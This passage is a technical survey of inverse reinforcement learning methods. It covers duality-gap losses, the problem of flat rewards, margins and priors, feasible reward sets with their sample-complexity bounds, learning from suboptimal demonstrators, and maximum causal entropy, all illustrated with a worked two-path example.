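minimise Σ μ₀(s) V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ R̂(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

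The constraints require V(s) to be at least the immediate reward of any action plus the discounted V of the next state. The smallest V that satisfies them is the optimal value function under R̂, so the minimum is the value of the best policy.

The dual program looks for an occupancy measure instead:

maximise Σ d(s, a) R̂(s, a), subject to d ≥ 0 and, for every s, Σₐ d(s, a) = μ₀(s) + γ Σ τ(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

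The equation sets visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that the solutions of these constraints are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. Dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's action probabilities.

To connect the programs, multiply each inequality in the first by d(s, a) and add them all up:

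Σ d(s, a) R̂(s, a) ≤ Σ d(s, a) [V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] = Σ μ₀(s) V(s).

The equality follows from the visit equation. Any V that satisfies the constraints therefore gives an upper limit on the value of every policy. Strong duality says that the lowest such limit equals the value of the best policy, so

L_gap(R̂) = minimum over V of [Σ μ₀(s) V(s) − Σ d_E(s, a) R̂(s, a)], subject to the constraints on V,

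where d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy. This expression is linear in R̂ and V together, and so are the constraints. The learner can treat both as unknowns and solve one program, with nm + n unknowns and nm inequalities for n states and m actions. If it stops early, any V that satisfies the constraints still gives an upper bound on the gap.

For the reversed candidate, the constraints are V(B) ≥ 1.45, V(C) ≥ 1.55, V(A) ≥ 0.5 V(B) and V(A) ≥ 0.5 V(C). The smallest possible V(A) is 0.775. The demonstrator earns 0.725, so the duality gap is 0.05.

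The demonstrator's occupancy also satisfies the visit equation, so the loss can be rewritten as

Σ d_E(s, a) [V(s) − R̂(s, a) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

When V is the optimal value function, each bracket is the regret of one action, and the loss is then the total regret of the demonstrator's actions under the candidate reward. Regret also predicted people's choices between clips in Knox and colleagues' experiment.

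### From inequalities to a single program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) uses linear inequalities to describe the rewards under which a demonstrator's policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) restates Ng and Russell's optimization program for rewards that depend only on the state. If the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, it can write the demonstrator's value function as a linear function of the reward. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the demonstrator's action gives the next state an average value at least as high as any other action would. On a 16 × 16 grid, solving the program took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy under the recovered reward matched the true best policy in 94% of states.

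Those inequalities require the demonstrator's action in every state, even states she never reaches, whereas the duality gap requires only her occupancy. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) points out that a program built on duality works however complicated her policy is, even if her choices depend on the whole history.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed or distance to other cars. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If an agent's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found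 so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε.

Suppose the features in the two-path problem are being at B and being at C, and the first policy goes through C. The weights with the widest margin are then positive for B and negative for C. The best policy for these weights goes through B, as the demonstrator does, so the algorithm stops. Larger problems need many rounds, each of which requires solving a control problem. Abbeel and Ng guarantee the agent's performance but say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

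Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds with one linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known rewards, and they look for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the demonstrator:

v* = maximum over policies of the smallest value of Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π_E) over the k known rewards.

By duality, v* is also the smallest duality gap over all weighted averages of the known rewards. If v* is positive, no reward in the class makes the demonstrator optimal, and the agent beats her by at least v* under the true reward, whichever one it is. For example, if the path through B is better by at least 0.2 under every known reward and the demonstrator goes through C, the agent goes through B and gains at least 0.2.

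Operations researchers arrived at the same loss separately, through inverse optimisation, which infers the objective of an optimisation problem from observed solutions. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) calls it the absolute suboptimality loss and traces the linear case to Ahuja and Orlin (2001). It recommends the loss because it is easy to compute, but warns that it lacks statistical guarantees. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) notes that, for linear problems, the loss coincides with one based on first-order optimality conditions. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, connect the two literatures. They show that, if the demonstrator is optimal for some reward in the class, the rewards that minimise the gap are exactly those for which she is optimal.

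### A guarantee from recorded runs

These programs use the transition function τ and the demonstrator's exact occupancy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates both from N recorded runs of H steps by the demonstrator. It loosens the visit equation to allow for estimation errors and accepts any reward whose estimated gap is at most a chosen tolerance ε_g.

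Their guarantee uses rewards between −1 and 1 and scales occupancies to sum to one. It compares the demonstrator with policies that visit each state-action pair at most κ times as often as she does. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, and after dropping a factor just below 1, her shortfall under any accepted reward is at most

ε_g + (1 + κ)γ^H + √(2 log(1/δ)/N) + κ √(2nm log(2/δ)/N).

The term with γ^H comes from cutting the runs off after H steps, and the last two come from having finitely many runs. Kim and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 10 states, 2 actions, a discount of 0.95 and runs of 20 steps. With κ = 5, the cut-off term alone is 2.15 in those problems, which exceeds the maximum possible shortfall of 2. With κ = 10, reducing the cut-off term to 0.1 takes runs of 92 steps, and reducing the last term to 0.1 at 97% confidence takes about two million runs. The method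 did well in the experiments with far less data than this. Its policies were generally closer to the true best policy than those from a likelihood-based method that solves a control problem inside each update.

The guarantee is also limited to policies that stay on moves the demonstrator makes. Kim and colleagues write that a large enough κ includes every policy, but their proof replaces each occupancy with its ratio to the demonstrator's and sets that ratio to zero where she never goes, so visits to those places are not counted. In the two-path problem, a log of runs through B contains no constraint on C, and the method gives every unseen move a reward of 0. A reward of −1 for both moves through B then has an estimated gap of zero, although an agent trained on it would go through C. To rule out this reward, a learner needs to know that the path through C exists, which unlabelled runs by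 other agents could show. Kim and colleagues leave data from other policies to future work.

### Flat rewards, and why noise makes them worse

Even with complete knowledge of the environment, the learner may settle on a reward that is the same everywhere, because such a reward has a gap of zero whenever all runs last equally long. The set of rewards that Kim and colleagues estimate always contains the zero reward. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes the same weakness in inverse optimisation generally, where the loss degenerates if some choice of parameters makes the objective zero.

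The true reward does at least as well as the flat reward when the demonstrator is perfect, but worse when she makes mistakes. The Boltzmann demonstrator goes through B 62% of the time. Let D̂ be the return through B minus the return through C under the candidate reward. If D̂ is positive, her gap is 0.38D̂, because she takes the worse path 38% of the time. If D̂ is negative, her gap is 0.62|D̂|. The loss is lowest at D̂ = 0, so more data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The learner also prefers the reversed candidate, with a gap of 0.03, to the true reward, with a gap of 0.19, because her mistakes lose less return under the reversed candidate.

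A learner that knows the demonstrator's Boltzmann model can recover the true difference from these mistakes, as the first section showed. The duality gap does not assume a noise model, so it cannot distinguish a demonstrator who cares little from one who errs often.

### Margins

Ng and Russell addressed flat rewards by choosing the compatible reward that most clearly separates the demonstrator from the alternatives. Their program maximises the difference in value between her action and the best alternative, summed over states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, a penalty that favours simple rewards. A limit on the size of each reward keeps the difference finite.

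In the two-path problem, with rewards attached to B and C and limited to the range from −2 to 2, the program gives B a reward of 2 and C a reward of −2 when λ is below 1. The true rewards are 2 and 1, so the program finds the right path but greatly exaggerates how bad the other one is. If λ is 1 or more, the zero reward is optimal again. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker give a formula for the value of λ at which the rewards collapse to zero, and suggest searching for a λ just below it. They also note that zero can be the only solution when a demonstrator keeps changing her goal. In that case, they split her record where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each part.

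A later version, in Dong's *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires each demonstrated action to lead every alternative by at least 1 and penalizes any shortfall. In the two-path problem, the loss is max(0, 1 − D̂) when the demonstrator chooses B and max(0, 1 + D̂) when the demonstrator chooses C. The margin columns below show the average of these losses over the demonstrator's choices.

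| Reward | Gap, always B | Margin, always B | Gap, Boltzmann | Margin, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Shaped candidate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Zero for every move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed candidate | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

The margin orders the rewards correctly for both demonstrators. With the Boltzmann demonstrator, the loss is lowest at D̂ = 1, which has the right sign but is twice the true size. The sign is right because this demonstrator chooses the better path more than half the time.

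A margin also allows a bound on regret, which a small gap alone does not. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, and that under R̂ any other action, followed by a return to her policy, costs at least c. Suppose a trained agent's value under R̂ is η below hers. Each departure from her policy costs the agent at least c, so its discounted number of departures is at most η/c. If one departure can lose at most Δ in true return, then

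J(π_E) − J(agent) ≤ Δη/c.

The agent's regret is at most this amount plus the demonstrator's own regret. A flat reward has c = 0, and the bound disappears.

A demonstrator's choices are often not clearly better than the alternatives, although using a margin assumes they are. A driver who picks one of two nearly equal routes gives the learner the same evidence as a driver who avoids a cliff, and a fixed margin requires the chosen option to beat the alternative by the same amount in both cases.

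### Normalisation and prior guesses

Another remedy is to restrict the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires them to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs. This fixes the scale, so a gap of 0.05 has a definite meaning. It also excludes the zero reward, but not other flat rewards. In the two-path problem, a reward of 0.25 for every move satisfies the rule, gives both paths a return of 0.375 and has a gap of zero.

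Dividing the gap by the difference between the best and worst policies' values under R̂ would remove the effect of scale. The reversed candidate would score 0.05/0.05 = 1, the worst possible score, and the shaped candidate would still score 0. However, a flat reward's score would be undefined (0/0), and the loss would lose the linearity that was the reason for using duality.

Junca and Leiva start from a guess at the reward and stay close to it. In terms of rewards instead of the costs they use, their loss is

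α Σ (R̂(s, a) − R_guess(s, a))² + L_gap(R̂),

where α sets how much the learner trusts the guess. They prove that, at the minimum, the solution also contains a policy that is optimal under the learned reward, so the learner gets both from one problem. Their algorithm needs only sampled transitions and samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, but it must be able to sample the outcome of any action in any state. Their bound on the number of iterations grows as n³m² with the guess and only slightly faster than nm without it.

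The guess breaks ties among compatible rewards, so it is most useful when it is nearly right. If the guess ranks the paths correctly, the learner keeps it. Suppose the guess is the reversed candidate and the demonstrator always goes through B. For any α up to 25, the learner changes the guess just enough to make the demonstrator optimal. It raises the rewards for A to B and for leaving B by 0.02 and 0.01, and lowers those for the path through C by the same amounts. The gap is then zero, but both paths have a return of 0.75, so the agent is indifferent and may still go through C. If α is above 25, the agent strictly prefers C. A wrong guess therefore leads to a tie at best, unless the learner also imposes a margin.

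*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) changes the control problem to rule out flat rewards. It adds a bonus such as entropy to the value of a policy, so that each reward has only one best policy.

### Adding evidence of what is worse

Kim and colleagues suggest comparing the demonstrator with a policy known to be poor. From the rewards with a small enough gap, the learner picks the one that maximises the demonstrator's lead over a policy that acts at random. In the two-path problem, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a known environment, this gives 1 to each move through B and −1 to each move through C. The method assumes only that the demonstrator does better than random, which is rarely false. But comparing with one bad policy reveals little about how the alternatives differ. A third path that the random policy also takes would get −1 for each move,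 whether it was almost as good as B or far worse.

Comparisons between trajectories supply more detail. Each comparison adds a linear constraint requiring the preferred trajectory's return under R̂ to be at least the other's minus a slack ε_r, so the problem remains a linear program. This method needs no model of how people make mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the learned rewards improved when comparisons were added to the demonstrations, and improved further when people also rated how much better one trajectory was than the other.

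They also prove that if a reward satisfies the constraints for N_q comparisons, then with probability 1 − δ it violates the constraint on a new comparison with probability at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N_q)). For 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, this is about 4%. The proof assumes the reward was fixed before the comparisons were collected, so a reward fitted to those same comparisons needs a looser bound. The zero reward also satisfies every constraint, since it never gives the loser a higher return.

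A strict comparison excludes the zero reward by requiring the winner to lead by some amount. If a rater says that the path through B is better than the path through C by at least 0.1, the zero reward, the constant reward and the reversed candidate all fail, and the true and shaped rewards pass. This works only if raters agree. If one rater says that B leads by 0.1 and another says that C does, no reward satisfies both. A solution then requires a slack of at least 0.1, and a slack of exactly 0.1 allows only rewards that make the two paths equal.

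## Estimating the whole set of compatible rewards

Margins, normalisation and prior guesses all commit the learner to one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations. The learner can instead keep all of them and choose later. This feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, or suboptimal by no more than a stated amount. In the two-path problem, if an optimal demonstrator always goes through B, the set contains every reward with D ≥ 0, where D is again the return through B minus the return through C.

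In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) write each compatible reward in the form described in the first section, as a shaping term minus a penalty of zero or more on every action that the demonstrator never takes. The penalty is the action's regret, so in the two-path problem the penalty on moving from A to C is D.

### A loss between sets

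A learner has to estimate the set from data, so it needs a loss that compares an estimated set Y with the true set X. The usual one is the Hausdorff distance, which builds on an inner distance d between single rewards:

dist(X, Y) = max{ max over R in X of [min over R′ in Y of d(R, R′)], max over R′ in Y of [min over R in X of d(R, R′)] }.

The first part is large if the estimate misses a compatible reward, and the second is large if the estimate includes a reward far from every compatible one. Both are necessary because an estimate containing only one compatible reward would make the second part zero, and an estimate containing all rewards would make the first part zero.

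Suppose the estimate contains only rewards with D ≥ 0.3. All of them are compatible, so the second part is zero. But the estimate omits the zero reward, and raising its D to 0.3 requires changing the reward for each of the four moves by at least 0.1. If we measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any move, the Hausdorff distance is 0.1.

The inner distance determines what a small loss means. In the table, H is the number of steps, ε is the size of the inner distance, and there is no discount.

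| Inner distance | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Largest difference in reward at any state, action and step | Optimal state-action values to within Hε, and regret to within 2Hε |
| Largest difference in optimal state-action values | Regret to within 2Hε |
| Largest regret, from any state, of a policy that is optimal under the other reward | Regret directly |
| Average difference over the log's visits, plus the largest difference outside them | Rewards where the log has data, on average |

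Metelli and colleagues prove the results in the first two rows. With 10 steps and a largest reward difference of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.2. But this guarantee applies to matched pairs of rewards, so it ensures only that the estimated set contains some reward close to the true one, and the learner doesn't know which. Even a perfect estimate of the set for the demonstrator that goes through B contains the zero reward, and an agent optimizing that reward may go through C and lose 0.5. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the set carries over to a single reward chosen from it.

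A good model of the environment produces a good estimate of the set of compatible rewards. Let ρ be the largest summed error in the next-state probabilities, multiplied by the number of steps remaining. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the learner knows which actions the demonstrator takes, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, measured by the largest difference in reward, is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With 10 steps and a summed error of 0.01, ρ is at most 0.1 and the distance is at most about 0.18. The learner doesn't need to know how often the demonstrator takes each action, because an optimal demonstrator takes only optimal actions.

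This result fails under common restrictions on the reward. Suppose one action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time, another leads there exactly half the time, and the demonstrator takes the first. If rewards may depend only on the state, the good state must be worth at least as much as the alternative. A small estimation error can make the first action appear to lead there slightly less than half the time, which reverses the inequality and moves the set by at least 1. Requiring the reward to be the same at every step can also cause a jump, and requiring a margin can leave the estimated set empty. Metelli and colleagues take this as a limit on estimating the set through a transition model, and say that it doesn't make state-only rewards unlearnable in general.

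### How many samples a simulator must supply

Metelli and colleagues first assume a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state, action and step. Their algorithm samples every combination equally often until its confidence intervals are narrow enough. To bring the Hausdorff distance down to ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples of the order of

H³nm(n + log(1/δ))/ε²,

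for n states and m actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many. Doubling the number of states takes nearly four times as many when there are many of them. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, one factor of H disappears.

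The two terms in the bracket come from two hard cases. In the first, one action leads to a good state slightly more often than the rest, and the learner has to identify that action with a failure probability of at most δ. In the second, each action shifts the probabilities of many next states by small amounts, and the learner has to estimate all these shifts accurately because it doesn't know which state will be rewarded. Jin and colleagues' result on exploring before the reward is known has the extra factor of n for the same reason.

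With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 26 million samples. The full upper bound, including constants and logarithms, is about 4 billion, or about 400 million if the transition probabilities don't change between steps. These are worst-case guarantees, and an easy environment may need far fewer samples.

### What a fixed log leaves undecided

Most learners have recorded trajectories but no simulator. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) assume two sets of trajectories, one from a deterministic expert and one from another policy, which need not perform well. They require the expert to be optimal only from the starting states, because nobody can observe what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

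A log doesn't show where the actions missing from it lead, so Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets of rewards. The inner set contains the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour under every environment that fits the log, and the outer set contains those compatible under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and the paper proves that no tighter pair can be learned from such data.

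Suppose every logged run in the two-path problem goes through B, and the learner knows only that the other move from A leads to B, C or the end. The true reward belongs to the inner set, because wherever that move leads, the return is at most the expert's, which is 1. Under the reversed candidate, the move returns 0.775 if it leads to C, more than the expert's 0.725, and 0 if it leads to the end. The reversed candidate therefore belongs to the outer set but not the inner one, and the learner cannot rule it out from the log. Enough runs through C, good or bad, would let the learner rule it out.

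Expert data alone have another limitation. Suppose the true reward also gave 0.1 for moving from A to C. The path through B would still be better, earning 1 against 0.6. But the data don't show that the other move leads to C. If it led to B, it would earn 1.1, so this reward is not in the inner set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in general, when the data contain only a deterministic expert's runs, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. A learner restricted to the inner set therefore can't represent an expert who gives up a larger immediate reward for a later one. Data on where the other actions lead remove this limit when those actions lead somewhere different from the expert's action.

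The amount of data depends on the inner distance. Lazzati and colleagues divide differences by the largest reward in either function and add them up over the steps, which gives a scale from 0 to 2H. For the average difference, their first algorithm, IRLO, needs a number of logged runs of the order of

H³Z log(1/δ)(log(1/δ) + n)/ε²,

where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the log can contain, plus enough runs to see each of them at least once. In the problem with 10 states, if the log covers all 200 combinations, an error of 1 on the scale from 0 to 20 takes about 8 million runs before constants and logarithms. The number of expert runs doesn't depend on ε, because the learner only has to see every state she visits. If the rarest comes up in 1% of her runs, about 300 runs contain it with 95% confidence.

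For the largest difference, H/p replaces Z, where p is the probability of the rarest combination in the log. If that combination occurs once in 1,000 runs, the learner needs 390 million runs, about 50 times as many.

With limited data, IRLO's estimated set can include incompatible rewards or omit compatible ones. A second algorithm, PIRLO, accounts for every environment within a confidence interval of the estimated one and returns two sets. With high probability, the inner set contains only compatible rewards and the outer set omits none. A user can therefore check a reward from any other method: with the same high probability, it is compatible if it lies in the inner set and incompatible if it lies outside the outer set. Otherwise it is undecided. This guarantee adds a term proportional to H⁶/q to the amount of data needed, where q is the probability of the rarest of the expert's steps in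 the second log. With q = 0.1, that is another 390 million runs.

### Adding demonstrators who make mistakes

Adding demonstrations from a suboptimal expert can shrink the true set of compatible rewards, even though more data from the same expert cannot. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) combines one optimal expert with several others, and assumes the learner knows a limit on how far each of them falls short of optimal. Each extra expert limits the discounted sum of the penalties on actions that she takes but the optimal expert doesn't.

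In the two-path problem, suppose a second demonstrator always goes through C, with a declared shortfall of at most 0.6. Her shortfall is D, so the set of compatible rewards shrinks from D ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ D ≤ 0.6.

| Reward | D | Demonstrator through B | Demonstrator through C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | allows | allows |
| Shaped candidate | 0.5 | allows | allows |
| Zero for every move | 0 | allows | allows |
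| Reversed candidate | −0.05 | excludes | allows |
| True reward, doubled | 1 | allows | excludes |

The cap doesn't affect the best path here, but it matters if conditions change. If a toll of 0.7 appeared on the way to B, every reward in the smaller set would favour C, while rewards in the larger set would disagree. Poiani and colleagues note that an extra expert adds nothing when she behaves exactly like the optimal one or when her declared shortfall is so large that no policy could exceed it.

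*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) does not assume an optimal expert. For each demonstrator k, it requires the duality gap to be at most a declared level ε_k. The best policy's value under R̂ is the same for every demonstrator, so they can all share one set of state values V, and each demonstrator adds one linear constraint to the program in the previous section. The feasible set is the intersection of these constraints. Policy values here use occupancies that sum to one.

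Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, provided the old constraints stay. It shrinks strictly exactly when her declared level is below her largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition is

ε_new < α/|Z|,

where Z now stands for the state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of her visits that falls outside them. The proof gives a reward of 1/|Z| to each visited pair and 0 to the rest. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, and the new one falls short by α/|Z|, so her constraint removes it. With 100 visited pairs and 30% of her visits elsewhere, a declared level below 0.003 is enough. The number is small because the rewards must sum to one.

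### Two recovery theorems and a weak spot

The paper also bounds W, the largest shortfall that a truly optimal policy could have under any reward in the set. The first theorem applies to a mixture of the demonstrators in any proportions. If the mixture's occupancy differs from the optimal policy's by a total of Δ, and the average of the demonstrators' declared levels, weighted in the same proportions, is ε, then W ≤ Δ + ε. This holds because the mixture falls short by at most ε under any reward in the set, and moving from its occupancy to the optimal one changes the value by at most Δ, since no reward exceeds 1. With Δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, W is at most 0.07.

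The second theorem does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Let R′ be a reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, where δ is a tolerance, not a probability. Suppose some demonstrator k has a shortfall within δ of her declared level ε_k under some reward that makes the optimal policy best, and that the optimal policy's lead over her is larger under R′. Her shortfall under R′ is the optimal policy's shortfall, which is more than δ, plus its lead over her, which is more than ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so her constraint excludes R′. If every such R′ is excluded in this way by some demonstrator, then W ≤ δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough for any positive δ.

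But a small W doesn't guarantee low regret. A flat reward satisfies every constraint. If all the declared levels are positive, every reward close enough to flat does too, including some that slightly favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose one demonstrator goes through B 90% of the time, with a declared level of 0.05. Her shortfall is 0.1D if D is positive and 0.9|D| otherwise, so her constraint allows any D between −0.056 and 0.5. W is only 0.056, but the set contains the reversed candidate, which has the largest possible regret.

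### Where likelihoods go wrong

The feasible-set method has an advantage over methods that fit one reward to all the data. The paper constructs a choice between two actions, with one demonstrator who nearly always takes the right one and many who always take the wrong one. The bad demonstrators have a declared level of 1, which does not constrain the set, so the good demonstrator alone determines it and W is tiny. A maximum-entropy estimator gives each bad demonstrator less weight, but enough of them still outweigh the good one. If β is 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, 27 bad demonstrators make the learned reward favour the wrong action by at least 0.5. This error stays constant however close to optimal the good demonstrator is.

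No one in this construction follows the estimator's assumed model, because a person who always picks the worse action isn't Boltzmann-rational for any positive β. The construction shows the danger of assuming the wrong model, and a learner with the right model would not make this mistake.

The construction for ranking losses has three actions. The best demonstrator takes the first action, two mediocre ones almost always take the second, and a bad one takes the third. The data contain three correct comparisons, each between the bad demonstrator and one of the others. When rewards must sum to one, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with all the reward on the second action, because rewarding that action helps explain two comparisons, while rewarding the first mainly helps explain one. The failure disappears if the data also include the best demonstrator's wins over the mediocre ones, which move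 all the reward to the first action.

A grid-world experiment tested the method on 20 random maps of 20 × 20 squares, each with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. The kth demonstrator knew the first k portals in one case, and each demonstrator knew a single portal in the other. The table gives the shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
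|---|---|---|
| Growing skill, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing skill, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second case matters more, because none of its demonstrators is close to optimal. But a flat reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the numbers don't show how well an agent trained on the rewards would do.

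In the language-model experiment, each of five demonstrators knew one of five arithmetic tools and wrote a placeholder for the others. The experiment tested how often the reward model, built on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. A constant reward would succeed half the time. The feasible-set method succeeded 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%. Part of this difference probably arises because the feasible-set method also received a baseline answer made up entirely of placeholders, which it learned to score low, whereas the maximum-entropy model got placeholders only in the demonstrations, where they were common.

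### How much depends on the declared levels

The guarantees assume that every declared level is high enough to admit the true reward. In the two-path problem, the demonstrator through C falls short of optimal by 0.5. A declared level of 0.6 keeps the true reward. A level of 2 also keeps it but rules out few other rewards. A level of 0.4 excludes the true reward, but if the demonstrator through B has a level of 0, every remaining reward still makes the path through B at least as good as the path through C.

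If no demonstrator is optimal, the declared levels can determine which path the set mostly favours. Suppose someone wrongly declares a level of 0.1 for the demonstrator through C and 0.6 for the one through B. The set is then −0.6 ≤ D ≤ 0.1, most of which favours the worse path, even though the trajectories are the same as before.

The paper suggests treating unknown levels as settings to tune, starting with mild values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. The constraints alone cannot reveal a level that is too low, because the flat reward satisfies them at any level. Validation performance could reveal it, but measuring that performance requires independent evidence of what is good. Both experiments used a level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, even in the grid world, where their skills differed widely, which suggests some tolerance for inaccurate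 levels. Neither experiment tested levels chosen to be too low. The levels also depend on the units of reward. If rewards must sum to one, a shortfall in other units has to be divided by the total of the true reward, which the learner doesn't know.

### Picking one reward from the set

Even with a set of compatible rewards, an agent eventually has to act. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), they minimise the average loss instead.

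The rules differ when the set contains rewards with different optimal actions. Suppose 0 ≤ D ≤ 0.6 and a toll of 0.2 is added on the way to B. The path through B is then better by D − 0.2, which could be anything from −0.2 to 0.4 and has a true value of 0.3.

| Rule | Probability of B | Worst regret over the set | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pick, here the zero reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
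| Smallest worst-case regret | 2/3 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Centre of the range, D = 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Averaging is simple to compute because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The average regret over the set is a constant minus the policy's average value, which equals its value under the average reward. An agent can therefore plan with the centroid of the set to minimise average regret. Minimising the worst-case regret over a set of rewards, however, is computationally hard in general.

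The centroid depends on how one weights the rewards. Drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1 doesn't make all policies equally likely to be optimal. If B had two exits, half of the deterministic policies would go to B, yet B would be the better choice for 57% of such rewards, because the agent could take the better exit. Lazzati and Metelli change the region of allowed rewards so that each deterministic policy is optimal in an equal share of it, and give formulas for estimating the centroid from demonstrations alone.

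To estimate robustly how much better one policy is than another, the learner finds the smallest and largest differences in value over the set, m and M, and reports their midpoint. The error is at most (M − m)/2, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary member of the set could be wrong by as much as M − m. In Lazzati and Metelli's test on a small road with three kinds of object, the range after six pieces of feedback was −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.2 and the true difference was 0.39. The worst-case error was 0.82, compared with about 1.64 for an arbitrary member. The range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy was better.

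The Rob-ReL algorithm comes within ε of this worst-case error using on the order of nmH⁵ log(1/δ)/(ε²ξ²) runs per policy, where ξ is the margin by which some reward satisfies every constraint. Halving either ε or ξ quadruples the number of runs. With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps, ε and ξ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3.4 billion runs per policy, before constants and other logarithmic factors. The guarantee excludes demonstrators declared exactly optimal, because no reward can satisfy their constraint with any margin.

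When the output is a reward and the loss is a distance, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre, the reward whose distance to the farthest compatible reward is smallest. It may lie outside the compatible set. For example, if only two rewards were compatible, it could be halfway between them.

The May 2026 method extends Kim and colleagues' rule from the previous section to several demonstrators, and maximises their average lead over a poor baseline policy. For large problems, it minimises one loss over R̂ and V together:

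L = −(average demonstrator value − baseline value) + λ₁ · average over k of max(0, v₀ − Ĵ(π_k) − ε_k)² + λ₂ · average over logged steps of max(0, R̂(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s))²,

where v₀ is the average V over starting states, scaled like the policy values, and V(s′) is averaged over next states. The second term penalises violations of the declared levels, and the third applies the linear program's constraints on V, but only at steps in the log.

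This rule needs a baseline that is clearly worse than the demonstrators. In the two-path problem, with one demonstrator on each path, their average is the same as choosing a path at random. With a random baseline, the lead is therefore zero for every reward, so the rule doesn't favor any of them. With a baseline that always goes through C, the lead is proportional to D, so the rule picks D = 0.6, the declared level of the second demonstrator.

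## The entropy-regularised dual loss

Margins, prior guesses and poor baselines deal with flat rewards by adding information from outside the demonstrations. An entropy bonus instead changes the agent's objective by adding a reward for acting unpredictably, so that each reward function has exactly one best policy. For a flat reward in the two-path problem, that policy goes through B and C equally often, so a demonstrator who goes through B 62% of the time is evidence against a flat reward.

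### From matched features to a reward

Ziebart and colleagues built this bonus into inverse reinforcement learning in 2010, under the name maximum causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the method from a problem that contains no reward. Each step has a list of known features φ(s, a). F(π) denotes the average discounted total of each feature under a policy π, and F_E denotes the demonstrator's totals. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with F(π) = F_E earns as much reward as the demonstrator.

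Many policies can have the same totals. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random of them, because it assumes the least beyond the data. This choice also minimises a forecaster's expected log loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy,

H(π) = average of −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

and the problem is to maximise H(π) subject to F(π) = F_E.

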